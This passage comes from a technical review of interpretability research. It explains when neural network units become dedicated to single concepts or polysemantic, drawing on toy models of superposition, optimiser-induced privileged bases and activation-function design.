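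Martin ran a version of the second simulation using maximum informedness, a measure that gives credit for partial separation. He generated data with different levels of similarity and trained 1,080 networks, all of which learned to classify perfectly. Mean informedness was highest, at 0.81, when members of a class were very similar and the classes were very different from one another. It was between 0.58 and 0.65 when members of the same class were no more alike than members of different classes. Continuous inputs gave slightly higher scores than binary inputs but the same overall pattern, so continuous inputs alone do not seem to explain why the greyscale photographs produced dedicated units.

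In another experiment, he made some classes in a data set more internally similar than others. The larger the gap between a class's internal similarity and its similarity to other classes, the more selective its units were. But the networks did not need a selective unit for every class. In the ten-unit network described above, four of the ten classes were not any unit's preferred class, and the network still classified all their members correctly.

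### Shuffled digits and added pixels

To see whether this held for more realistic data, Martin altered a standard set of handwritten digit images in two ways. In one experiment, he randomly exchanged the labels of two, five or eight of the ten digits. In the other, he added four bright pixels to the top edge of every image of certain digits, in a different place for each digit, so that the pixels identified the digit perfectly. The networks had four hidden layers of ReLU units.

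| Digits altered | Mean informedness, shuffled labels | Mean informedness, added pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| All 10 | not tested | 0.55 |

Shuffling the labels clearly reduced selectivity, most strongly for the shuffled digits. With eight digits shuffled, about 4,000 of the 6,500 hidden units were most selective for one of the two digits that kept their correct labels.

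But the networks may still have had units dedicated to the shuffled digits' shapes. The scores are based on labels, not shapes, and after shuffling, images of the digit 3 could have up to eight labels. A unit that responded to every 3 and nothing else would therefore get a low score. The result shows that networks rarely dedicate units to arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show that they have fewer dedicated units overall. Accuracy also fell to 60% with eight digits shuffled, mainly because the smaller networks couldn't memorise so many arbitrary labels.

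The added pixels increased selectivity, but not in proportion to the number of digits that had them. Selectivity was highest when only five digits had the pixels, and Martin could not explain why. Training may have ended too early when all ten digits had them, because the task was easier. Those networks stopped after an average of 281 passes through the data, compared with 557 when five digits had the pixels. The 2018 team had found that selectivity increased during training, so the shorter training may have offset some of the pixels' effect. Nobody seems to have tested this by training all the networks for the same time.

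A shared feature made units more selective on average, but even a perfectly predictive one rarely led to a dedicated unit. Only 12 of 30,231 units separated a digit from all the others, the best by a margin of 0.19. The units that Martin chose to show in the figures were all selective for digits with the added pixels.

Predictiveness may also explain why only the Karpathy networks trained on source code had units for "if" statements. Martin points out that "if" in code comes with a strict syntax that helps to predict the next characters. The word is much less useful for predicting what follows in a novel.

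These results don't completely refute the older expectation, which was mostly about individual items. A unit can respond to very few inputs without being selective for a class, if those inputs come from different classes. Evidence on whether arbitrary mappings make units respond to fewer inputs is mixed. Shuffling eight digits reduced the share of images that activated the average unit from 62% to 47%, as the older view predicts. But in the generated data, the average unit responded to more inputs in the arbitrary sets (87% to 89%) than in the most systematic set (83%).

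### Specialisation across many tasks

A network trained on only one classification needs to represent little except the classes. Brains and language models have to do many things with the same input, so their units might specialise by task. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks from neuroscience experiments, which involved working memory, decisions, categorisation and the suppression of responses. After training, the units formed clusters that specialised in different cognitive processes. Several tasks could require the same process, so a cluster could serve more than one task. The researchers could also get the network to perform certain tasks by combining the instructions for others.

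Specialised clusters don't necessarily mean that the network had built a separate circuit for each process, as Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) showed in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*. They trained a network on the same 20 tasks after removing every connection between hidden units, so that each unit could feed back only to itself. It learned faster than a fully connected network and became just as accurate. It also had 12 specialised clusters by the measure that Yang's team had used, which compares how much a unit's activity varies in each task.

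Without its activation function, a unit of this kind updates its activation by

$$h_{t+1} = Wh_t + b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is its input and $W$ is the weight of its connection to itself. If $W$ is close to 1, the unit adds up its inputs and so remembers them. If $W$ is close to 0, it reflects only the latest input. The trained network had units of both types. Removing those with low weights did no harm, while removing those with high weights reduced performance to chance on every task except two that required no memory.

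The clusters appear to have come from the connections between the input and hidden units. The input layer had a separate unit to signal each task, and tasks with similar requirements developed similar weights from these units. The clusters still reflected real specialisation, since units responded more in some tasks than in others. But this specialisation doesn't require recurrent connections between units, and giving each task its own input unit may have made the specialisation easier to learn.

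Networks can also reuse the same activity across tasks. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, cite work by Yang's group and by Driscoll and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on related tasks combined learned representations in new ways. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found similar reuse in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same neural subspaces (sets of directions in the activity of many neurons) carried the relevant information in more than one task. Such reuse does not require any neuron to be dedicated to that information.

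### Clean directions without dedicated units

When many tasks depend on the same few variables, representing each variable separately is useful. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) described each stimulus by five continuous variables. They scrambled these into an input in which only about 4% of units were active at a time, each responding to particular combinations of values. A feedforward network then learned several yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a randomly placed flat boundary through the five-dimensional space.

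The researchers trained a simple classifier on the layer before the output, using half of the space, and tested it on the other half. When the network was trained on eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90% accurate, which indicates that the network encoded the variables in much the same way across the space. When the network was trained on only one task, the layer mostly encoded the answer to that task.

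The reason is that the tasks have a common structure. Task $i$ is to decide which side of a boundary the stimulus $\mathbf{x}$ lies on, which depends on a weighted sum $\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$. All these sums depend on the same five numbers, however many tasks there are, so a network can solve every task by encoding those numbers along five directions. When the tasks instead divided the space into a grid and gave each cell a random answer, this common structure was missing and the network did not recover the variables well. But 15 regular tasks were enough to preserve most of the structure even alongside more than 45 grid tasks.

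This argument doesn't explain why a variable would get its own unit, because rotated directions would serve the tasks equally well. Context-dependent tasks may be different, since Johnston and Fusi report in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* that such tasks can lead to modular codes. In their 2023 experiments, however, tasks that applied to only part of the space still produced shared directions, although the network needed about 14 tasks instead of eight.

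Vafidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network must represent variables along separate directions. Suppose a network receives noisy observations of $D$ variables and gives the correct probability of "yes" for each of a set of yes-or-no tasks. If there are at least $D$ tasks, and their decision boundaries are oriented in enough different directions, the network's state must contain the best estimate of all the variables. With a sigmoid-like output, a weighted sum of activations can approximately recover each variable. The directions for different variables become closer to perpendicular as the number of tasks grows much larger than $D$.

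The proof works because, with noise, the distance to a boundary can be calculated from the probability. Suppose the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one task asks whether $x_1$ is positive and the correct probability is 0.977, the estimate of $x_1$ must be two standard deviations above zero, or 0.2. If a second task asks whether $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ is positive and the correct probability is also 0.977, that sum is also 0.2, so $x_2$ must be 0.1. Without noise, both answers would be "yes", and the network could discard the distances.

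In one study, recurrent networks with 64 ReLU units were trained on tasks with two variables. Probes trained on three quarters of the space explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter, almost as much as probes trained on the whole space. Yet individual units responded to both variables, as did units in a small transformer based on GPT-2. Only about 10% of the recurrent units were active at any moment, so neither sparse activity nor the privileged axes of a ReLU layer was enough to give each variable its own units.

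Input noise affects a network differently from dropout. It reaches the hidden units through their incoming weights, so it can push the network to encode distances accurately without favoring any unit's axis over other directions. Dropout removes units one at a time, so it does treat the units' axes differently from other directions. This may be why more input noise produced cleaner directions but no sign of dedicated units in Vafidis and colleagues' networks, while heavy dropout quadrupled the number of dedicated units in the 2018 networks.

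## What happens when there are more concepts than units

The networks of Vafidis and colleagues had far more units than variables, so there was room for dedicated units. A language model, by contrast, has to handle far more names, topics and turns of phrase than any of its layers has units, so most concepts have to share units or be left out.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in a very small network. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. A concept is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it using the same weights:

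$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on concept $i$ counts. Column $W_i$ of the weights is the direction for concept $i$. When another concept $j$ is present, it adds $(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j$ to the reading for concept $i$. This interference is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

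Without the ReLU, the best network stores the $m$ most important concepts at right angles and ignores the others, no matter how rare the concepts are. The ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile for rare concepts because it sets negative readings to zero, as in the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions for 20 concepts, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every concept was always present, the network stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A concept could therefore have its own dimension, share dimensions with other concepts, or not be stored at all.

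Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two concepts and one dimension, varying how rare the concepts were and how important the second was. The different outcomes appeared to form regions with sharp boundaries, which they call phase changes. In a simplified calculation, the best arrangement changes abruptly where the losses of two arrangements cross. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-concept case exactly in a comment published with the paper, and found that some of the transitions are gradual.

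### One unit for two concepts

Shi and colleagues work through a version of this case that needs only simple arithmetic. There is one hidden unit for two independent, equally important concepts, A and B. Each concept is present with probability $p$ and has strength 1 whenever it is present. The model has no biases.

The unit can represent only A, with a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B. It can also represent both concepts with weights of 1 and −1, so that a positive activation means A and a negative one means B. McGrath's solution suggests a third arrangement, in which both weights are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network reconstructs each concept as the average of the two. The table gives the total squared error for each input.

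| Input | Probability | Dedicated to A | Opposite signs | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | $p^2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average cost | | $p$ | $2p^2$ | $p(1-p)$ |

A unit dedicated to concept A misses concept B whenever B is present, which gives an expected error of $p$. If the two concepts share the unit with opposite signs, the network makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network detects neither. The expected error is then $2p^2$, which is less than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with the dedicated unit.

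The same-sign code has the lowest loss of the three when $p$ is above one third, although you can't tell from its unit which concept is present. So if the concepts are equally important, the dedicated unit is never the best option here. It can be the best option if B matters less. For example, if errors on B count only a tenth as much as errors on A, the dedicated unit has a loss of $0.1p$ and the opposite-sign code has a loss of $1.1p^2$, so the opposite-sign code is better than the dedicated unit only when $p$ is below 1/11.

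Leaving out biases slightly exaggerates the benefit of sharing. With a bias, the network could always output B's average value, $p$, which would lower the error of the dedicated unit to $p(1-p)$. The opposite-sign code would then have the lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

A more serious limitation is that the hidden unit has no activation function. A ReLU unit can't have a negative activation, so it would miss B when B occurs alone, and the opposite-sign code would have a loss of $p + p^2$, higher than the dedicated unit's. The calculation therefore shows when sharing a dimension reduces the loss, which isn't always the same as sharing a unit.

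The readout method also affects how much a researcher can recover from the unit. With opposite signs and $p = 0.1$, a readout with a ReLU explains 89% of the variance in each concept. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a concept that the network recovers well.

### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of a concept as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

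$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. A direction at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two opposite directions of equal length have a capacity of ½ each, and three directions at 120 degrees have ⅔ each. The capacities can't add up to more than $m$.

If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one concept than for another, moving capacity from the second to the first would improve the network. In the best network, a little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for all the concepts that share dimensions. A concept gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this when the concept's capacity reaches 1. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

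Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that squares its hidden activations and adds them up. In that network, concepts share units only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a concept's strength after rescaling to a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is high for concepts that are usually absent. For example, if a concept is present with probability $p$ and is then equally likely to be $+s$ or $-s$, its kurtosis is $1/p$, so such concepts share units only if $p$ is below one third.

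If $\lambda$ is the importance a concept needs to get a full dimension, concepts share dimensions when their importance is between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$. This range runs from 67% to 100% of $\lambda$ for concepts present a quarter of the time, and from 2% to 100% for concepts present 1% of the time. Rarity therefore greatly widens the range, mostly by including concepts that the network would otherwise drop.

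### From dimensions to units

Rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a concept can have a full dimension without having a dedicated unit. To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it privileged axes. With ten concepts and five units, many units were each dedicated to a single concept when concepts were common, and units became polysemantic as concepts became rarer. They showed the best of 1,000 networks for each level of rarity, so these results are better evidence of which code has the lowest loss than of what training usually finds.

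Copying an input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and trained networks often bypassed it. The next experiment therefore used a task that does require one, computing the absolute value of each concept's strength, which could now be negative. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, a network that doesn't share units between concepts needs two units per concept. With 40 units, it could handle only 20 of the 100 concepts.

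When the concepts were common, each unit was dedicated to a single concept. When they were rare enough, concepts shared units, and the network handled more concepts than it had units. At intermediate frequencies, the most important concepts tended to keep dedicated units. Many units had a large weight for one concept and small weights for others. Their strongest responses came almost entirely from the main concept, so a test based only on those responses would misclassify them as dedicated, as happened with the butterfly unit in AlexNet.

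This is strong evidence that a concept's rarity affects whether it gets its own unit, because the numbers of concepts and units stayed the same. The 2014 study of recurrent networks is also consistent with this, since word units developed only when there were fewer words than hidden units. However, each word also became rarer as the vocabulary grew, so the shortage of units and the rarity of words could both have contributed.

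### Rare concepts and limits on firing

Papers often use "sparsity" both for the rarity of concepts and for limits on how many units may be active at once. This is confusing because rarity makes concepts more likely to share units, while limits on active units usually make sharing less likely.

Suppose there are 100 concepts, each present in 1% of inputs. With 100 dedicated units, one unit is active on average. Ten units could also represent all 100 concepts by using a different set of three units for each (there are 120 such sets), but the average number of active units would rise to about 2.6. Sharing therefore suits a network that is short of units better than one that has to keep activity low.

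Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on hidden activity removes feature superposition from their toy models but raises the reconstruction loss. They also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's many sub-networks. If inactive units require no computation, replacing a shared unit with several dedicated ones need not increase the total computation.

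A limit on firing can have the opposite effect when concepts often occur together. If A and B usually appear at the same time and only one unit may be active, a unit for A misses B, but a unit for the pair captures both. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied this in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations with only a few active units. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that if every unit stands for one concept, then

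$$\text{average active units} + \text{average error} = \text{average concepts present}.$$

A tighter limit on active units must therefore increase the error, unless some units represent several concepts at once. In one small experiment, an autoencoder had three units for four concepts and could activate two units at a time. It started with nearly one concept per unit, and training moved it to a code that mixed concepts within units. Because the autoencoder also had fewer units than concepts, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

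### Computing with shared units

A layer also has to compute new concepts from the ones it stores, which requires many more units than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) considered tasks such as computing a chosen list of $m'$ logical ANDs, each of which is true when two particular concepts are both present. A network design that can handle any such list needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ units, whereas storing $m'$ concepts can take as few as about $\log m'$. For a million concepts, ignoring constant factors, computing takes about 4,500 units and storing takes about 20, both far fewer than the number of concepts.

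Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a way to compute the ANDs of many pairs of concepts without dedicating a unit to any pair. Each ReLU unit receives input from a random set of concepts and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of them are present. To detect whether concepts A and B are both present, the network averages all the units connected to both. Other pairs activate some of the same units, but this adds little error if few concepts are present at once. The proof applies only to very large networks. For a million concepts, one factor in the required number of units is already about 25 billion.

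These proofs establish that good shared codes exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over networks with 50 hidden units that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 concepts. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could achieve by handling 50 concepts perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that the concepts were sharing units. A follow-up found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the concepts in the target outputs. When the researchers removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

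Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on a corrected version. With squared error, the network handled half the concepts and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it shared units, using five to seven for each concept and assigning ten to twelve concepts to each unit. This makes sense because halving an error divides its square by four but its fourth power by sixteen, so replacing a few large errors with many smaller ones is more worthwhile under the fourth power. Whether a shortage of units leads to sharing therefore depends on the training objective, and also on the task, since the absolute-value networks shared units even with squared error.

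### Other reasons for polysemantic units

Language models have a great many polysemantic units. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 units in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 units, or 1.7%. The essay says that feature superposition probably causes a substantial part of this polysemanticity, but it also discusses three other possible causes.

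Concept directions can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the units, as in the earlier example of two rotated concepts. An activation function discourages this misalignment, but only weakly if the concepts are rare, because the errors it causes seldom occur. Chance in the starting weights can also put several concepts on one unit while other units are unused.

Sometimes the task itself calls for mixed units. The product of two numbers can be written as

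$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

and a network with four hidden units that learned to multiply used roughly this method. Its units responded to both numbers, although there were only two numbers for four units. Someone who treated the sum and the difference as the concepts could call the same units dedicated.

The network may instead use a nonlinear code, in which weak and strong activation along the same direction represent different things. A unit will then seem to respond to unrelated concepts even though no directions overlap. In one image network, rescaling a layer's activations changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen", which should not happen if a direction represents the same thing at every strength.

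Finally, a network could use a compositional code, in which units act like the digits of a binary number. Four on/off units can label 16 memorised items this way, and each unit is on for eight items that may have nothing in common. How this differs from feature superposition depends partly on what counts as a concept. If each item counts as one, the layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, but only one can be present at a time.

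To show that feature superposition is responsible, researchers would need to find more recoverable concepts than dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who examined Pythia, a family of open language models. Some units in the early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such units distinguished it almost perfectly. One would expect this from a shared code, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more concepts than units. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

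### How well the toy model describes language models

In Liu, Liu and Gore's version of the toy model, when most concepts share dimensions, the loss falls in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of concept frequencies. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), they tested this prediction on four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions.

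The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The first result is weak evidence, because random directions have the same average squared overlap. The second is stronger, but wider models usually have more layers too, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge could contribute to the lower loss.

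With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The measurements also concern the residual stream, which has no privileged axes. They are evidence of feature superposition in language models, but they can't show that it makes the MLP units polysemantic.

The toy model assumes that concepts occur independently, which is clearly wrong for text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one correctly raises the reading for the other. Interference can therefore help, and the calculation that assumes independent concepts overstates how much it harms the readings for related ones.

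With 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings formed clusters, which were weaker with 800 dimensions. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle. Language models have similar clusters and circles, which the standard toy model did not explain. Elhage and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this effect. Their networks put correlated concepts at right angles when there was enough room, close together when there was less, and merged them when there was less still.

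These findings make the toy model a less reliable guide to which concepts share units. But if overlap between related concepts is often helpful, it could produce units that respond to several similar things, and most researchers would not call such units polysemantic. Units that respond to unrelated concepts fit the toy model better, because those concepts rarely occur together.

Adding units tests more directly whether a shortage of them causes mixing. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and colleagues split each unit into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, this made the units less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially when there were many concepts per unit. Splitting the connections at random worked almost as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the gains came from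 having more units. But each new unit also had fewer inputs, which could have made it more selective even without a shortage.

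## Activation functions, starting weights and the optimiser

A layer with enough units for every concept may still spread each concept over many units, because giving each concept its own unit is only one of many equally good ways to represent them. Something has to favour dedicated units, and the activation function is the obvious candidate. The optimiser can also treat unit axes differently from other directions, and random starting weights can put two concepts on the same unit.

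### Why a concept would line up with a unit

Suppose a layer has two units and no activation function. The first unit is dedicated to concept A and the second to concept B, so the activations are $(a, b)$. The mixed units in the earlier example come from multiplying these activations by a rotation matrix:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next layer can undo the rotation with its own weights. If $W_1$ holds the weights into the layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, then

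$$W_2W_1x=(W_2R^{\mathsf T})(RW_1)x$$

for every input $x$, because $R^{\mathsf T}R$ is the identity matrix. The two networks always give the same output, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle. The units of such a layer therefore mean nothing in particular.

A ReLU breaks this symmetry. As in the earlier example, it sets the negative activations of the mixed units to zero, so the next layer cannot recover the concepts exactly. The only changes of axes that never cause such errors are reordering the units and multiplying their activations by positive numbers, and neither mixes concepts.

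But a network can avoid the errors without dedicated units. If no concept has a strength above 1, the first mixed unit never falls below −0.6, so adding a constant of 0.6 keeps it from going negative. The next layer can subtract the constant. The ReLU then changes nothing, and the mixed code works as well as the dedicated one. An activation function favours dedicated units only to the extent that the network uses the function's nonlinear part.

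### Unexpected axes in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because the transformer architecture gives the residual stream no privileged axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

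They measured the effect with kurtosis, this time calculated across all the coordinates for one token. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If the axes were arbitrary, the kurtosis should therefore be about 3. The measured value was far higher, but applying a random rotation to the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

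The researchers then ruled out two explanations for the extreme values. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and treats coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. The second was rounding error, which might make it useful to keep large and small numbers in different coordinates. To test this, they trained models that rotated the activations whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared along the axes the layers used for computation, but not along those of the residual stream. When each rotation was different, the extreme values almost disappeared, so the effect seems to build up only when many layers use the same axes.

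That left Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients (the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight). On the first step, this makes all nonzero updates the same size, so if the gradient for two weights is (0.8, 0.6), Adam changes both by the same amount. Along rotated axes, the same gradient might be (1, 0), and Adam would change only the first coordinate, which is a different direction. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction whichever axes are used. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam.

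In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value, but with gradient descent it stayed at the normal value. Gradient descent reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't due to one model having learned less.

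Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 in versions of GPT-2 trained with Adam and about 3 in those trained with gradient descent. They built a variant of Adam that calculates its updates along rotated axes, which removed the extreme values without making the model worse. This is the best evidence that Adam causes the extreme values, because the variant changes only the axes.

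However, none of this shows that the optimiser creates dedicated units. High kurtosis can show that the axes are special, but not that any of them stands for a concept. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and suspect that they represent nothing meaningful. A coordinate that is always large reveals little about the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some concept directions do line up with the extreme coordinates, but give no details. No unit in the recurrent networks that Martin trained with Adam reached the original threshold for a dedicated unit.

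### Two concepts that start on the same unit

Two concepts can end up on the same unit by accident, even when something favours aligning concepts with individual units. Lecomte and colleagues studied this in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), using a network like the toy model of feature superposition but with at least as many hidden units as concepts. Each input contained exactly one concept. The hidden units had no activation function, so the researchers added a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which favours concentrating each concept on a single unit.

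Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between concept $i$ and unit $k$, and let $\lVert W_i\rVert$ be the length of the concept's direction. Two forces act on each weight. Reducing the reconstruction error makes the weight grow in proportion to its own size, while the penalty shrinks it by a fixed amount $\lambda$ per unit of time. Ignoring interference from other concepts and a constant factor, the size of a nonzero weight changes at the rate

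$$(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}|-\lambda.$$

Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ grow, and smaller ones shrink. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the network gets better at representing the concept, the threshold rises and more weights fall below it and shrink away, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

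With $m$ units, two given concepts have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability $1/m$. What happens next depends on the signs of these weights:

- If the signs are the same, each concept raises the reading for the other. Training pushes both weights down, and at least one of them soon drops to zero.
- If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the ReLU at the output removes it. The error gives the network no reason to separate the concepts, so they continue to share the unit.

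There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ concepts, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared units is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac1m\times\frac12\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 concepts and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the results fitted this formula well. It predicts 64 shared units in the smallest network and still 4 in the largest, which has 16 times as many units as concepts. The predicted number falls below one only when a network has more than 16,384 units. Adding units is therefore an inefficient way to reduce accidental sharing, although it works well when the cause is a shortage of units. The researchers suggest copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and training further, hoping that each copy will specialise in one concept.

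The main weakness of the experiment is that two concepts never occurred together. When they do, their opposite signs cancel out, as in the earlier case of two concepts sharing one unit. A reader commenting on the work predicted that shared units would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if concepts occurred independently. Lecomte and colleagues answered that most unrelated concepts rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test it. The mechanism also relies on negative activations, which a ReLU unit can't have, and on a penalty that isn't common in modern networks. Shi and colleagues report that, in a later version of the work, the researchers found that noise can also preserve the accidental sharing, and observed the effect in trained models. The mechanism is a plausible cause of some polysemantic units, but nobody knows how many.

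### Equally good networks with different units

The optimiser's settings can also determine which of several equally good codes a network learns. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 concepts into 64 numbers, and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU units to recover them. Each concept was present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight concepts. They presented the concepts one at a time and counted a unit as dedicated if one concept accounted for more than 99.9% of the unit's total response to all of them.

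Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the optimiser's steps) reached the same loss with very different numbers of dedicated units. At low rates, many units responded to most of the concepts. At the highest rate, 503 concepts had one dedicated unit each, five had two, and the other four had units that came close to the threshold.

The dedicated units had negative biases, a bias being the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. A negative bias keeps a unit inactive unless its input is fairly strong, which filters out weak interference from other concepts. The researchers therefore started all the biases near −1. At first no unit was active, so the network couldn't learn, but a weight decay applied only to the biases slowly moved them towards zero until some units became active. This way, networks learned mostly dedicated units at every learning rate, with no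 increase in loss. A penalty on activity produced about as many dedicated units, but a strong penalty made the network less accurate.

The procedure was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to recover the absolute value of each concept's strength. Networks with more dedicated units had a lower loss on this task, but many networks failed to find such solutions even with negative starting biases. Finding them required either a high learning rate or a slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think fast decay moved the biases out of the useful range before the network had learned enough.

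With more units than concepts, networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than those that started with biases around zero, but with 256 to 512 units they did slightly worse. They also had fewer dedicated units when concepts were more common, and almost none when an average input contained 128 concepts. In the toy model, common concepts were more likely to get their own units. But here the input was already compressed, so the network could not tell concepts apart accurately when many were present at once.

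Even the networks with the most dedicated units had a group of highly polysemantic ones, 65 when the input had 64 numbers and 33 when it had 32. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these units calculated an almost perfectly linear function, and that their positive biases kept them above the ReLU's cut-off. As the rotation argument implies, nothing makes units used in this way line up with concepts.

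These results show that a polysemantic network isn't necessarily better at its task than one with dedicated units. They are weaker evidence that the units were fully dedicated, because each test input contained only one concept, while the training inputs usually contained several. A unit that responds to only one concept when each is presented alone might also respond to a combination of others.

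### An activation function designed to favour dedicated units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to strengthen the effect of the activation function in language models. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the units of an MLP layer compete. It multiplies each unit's input $x_i$ by that unit's share of a total:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

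SoLU turns the activation pattern (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a pattern of equal length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). So a concept on one unit keeps nearly all its strength, while a concept spread over four loses three quarters of it.

On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. One would expect this if language models store more concepts than they have units and SoLU makes it harder for concepts to share units. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU restored performance in models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

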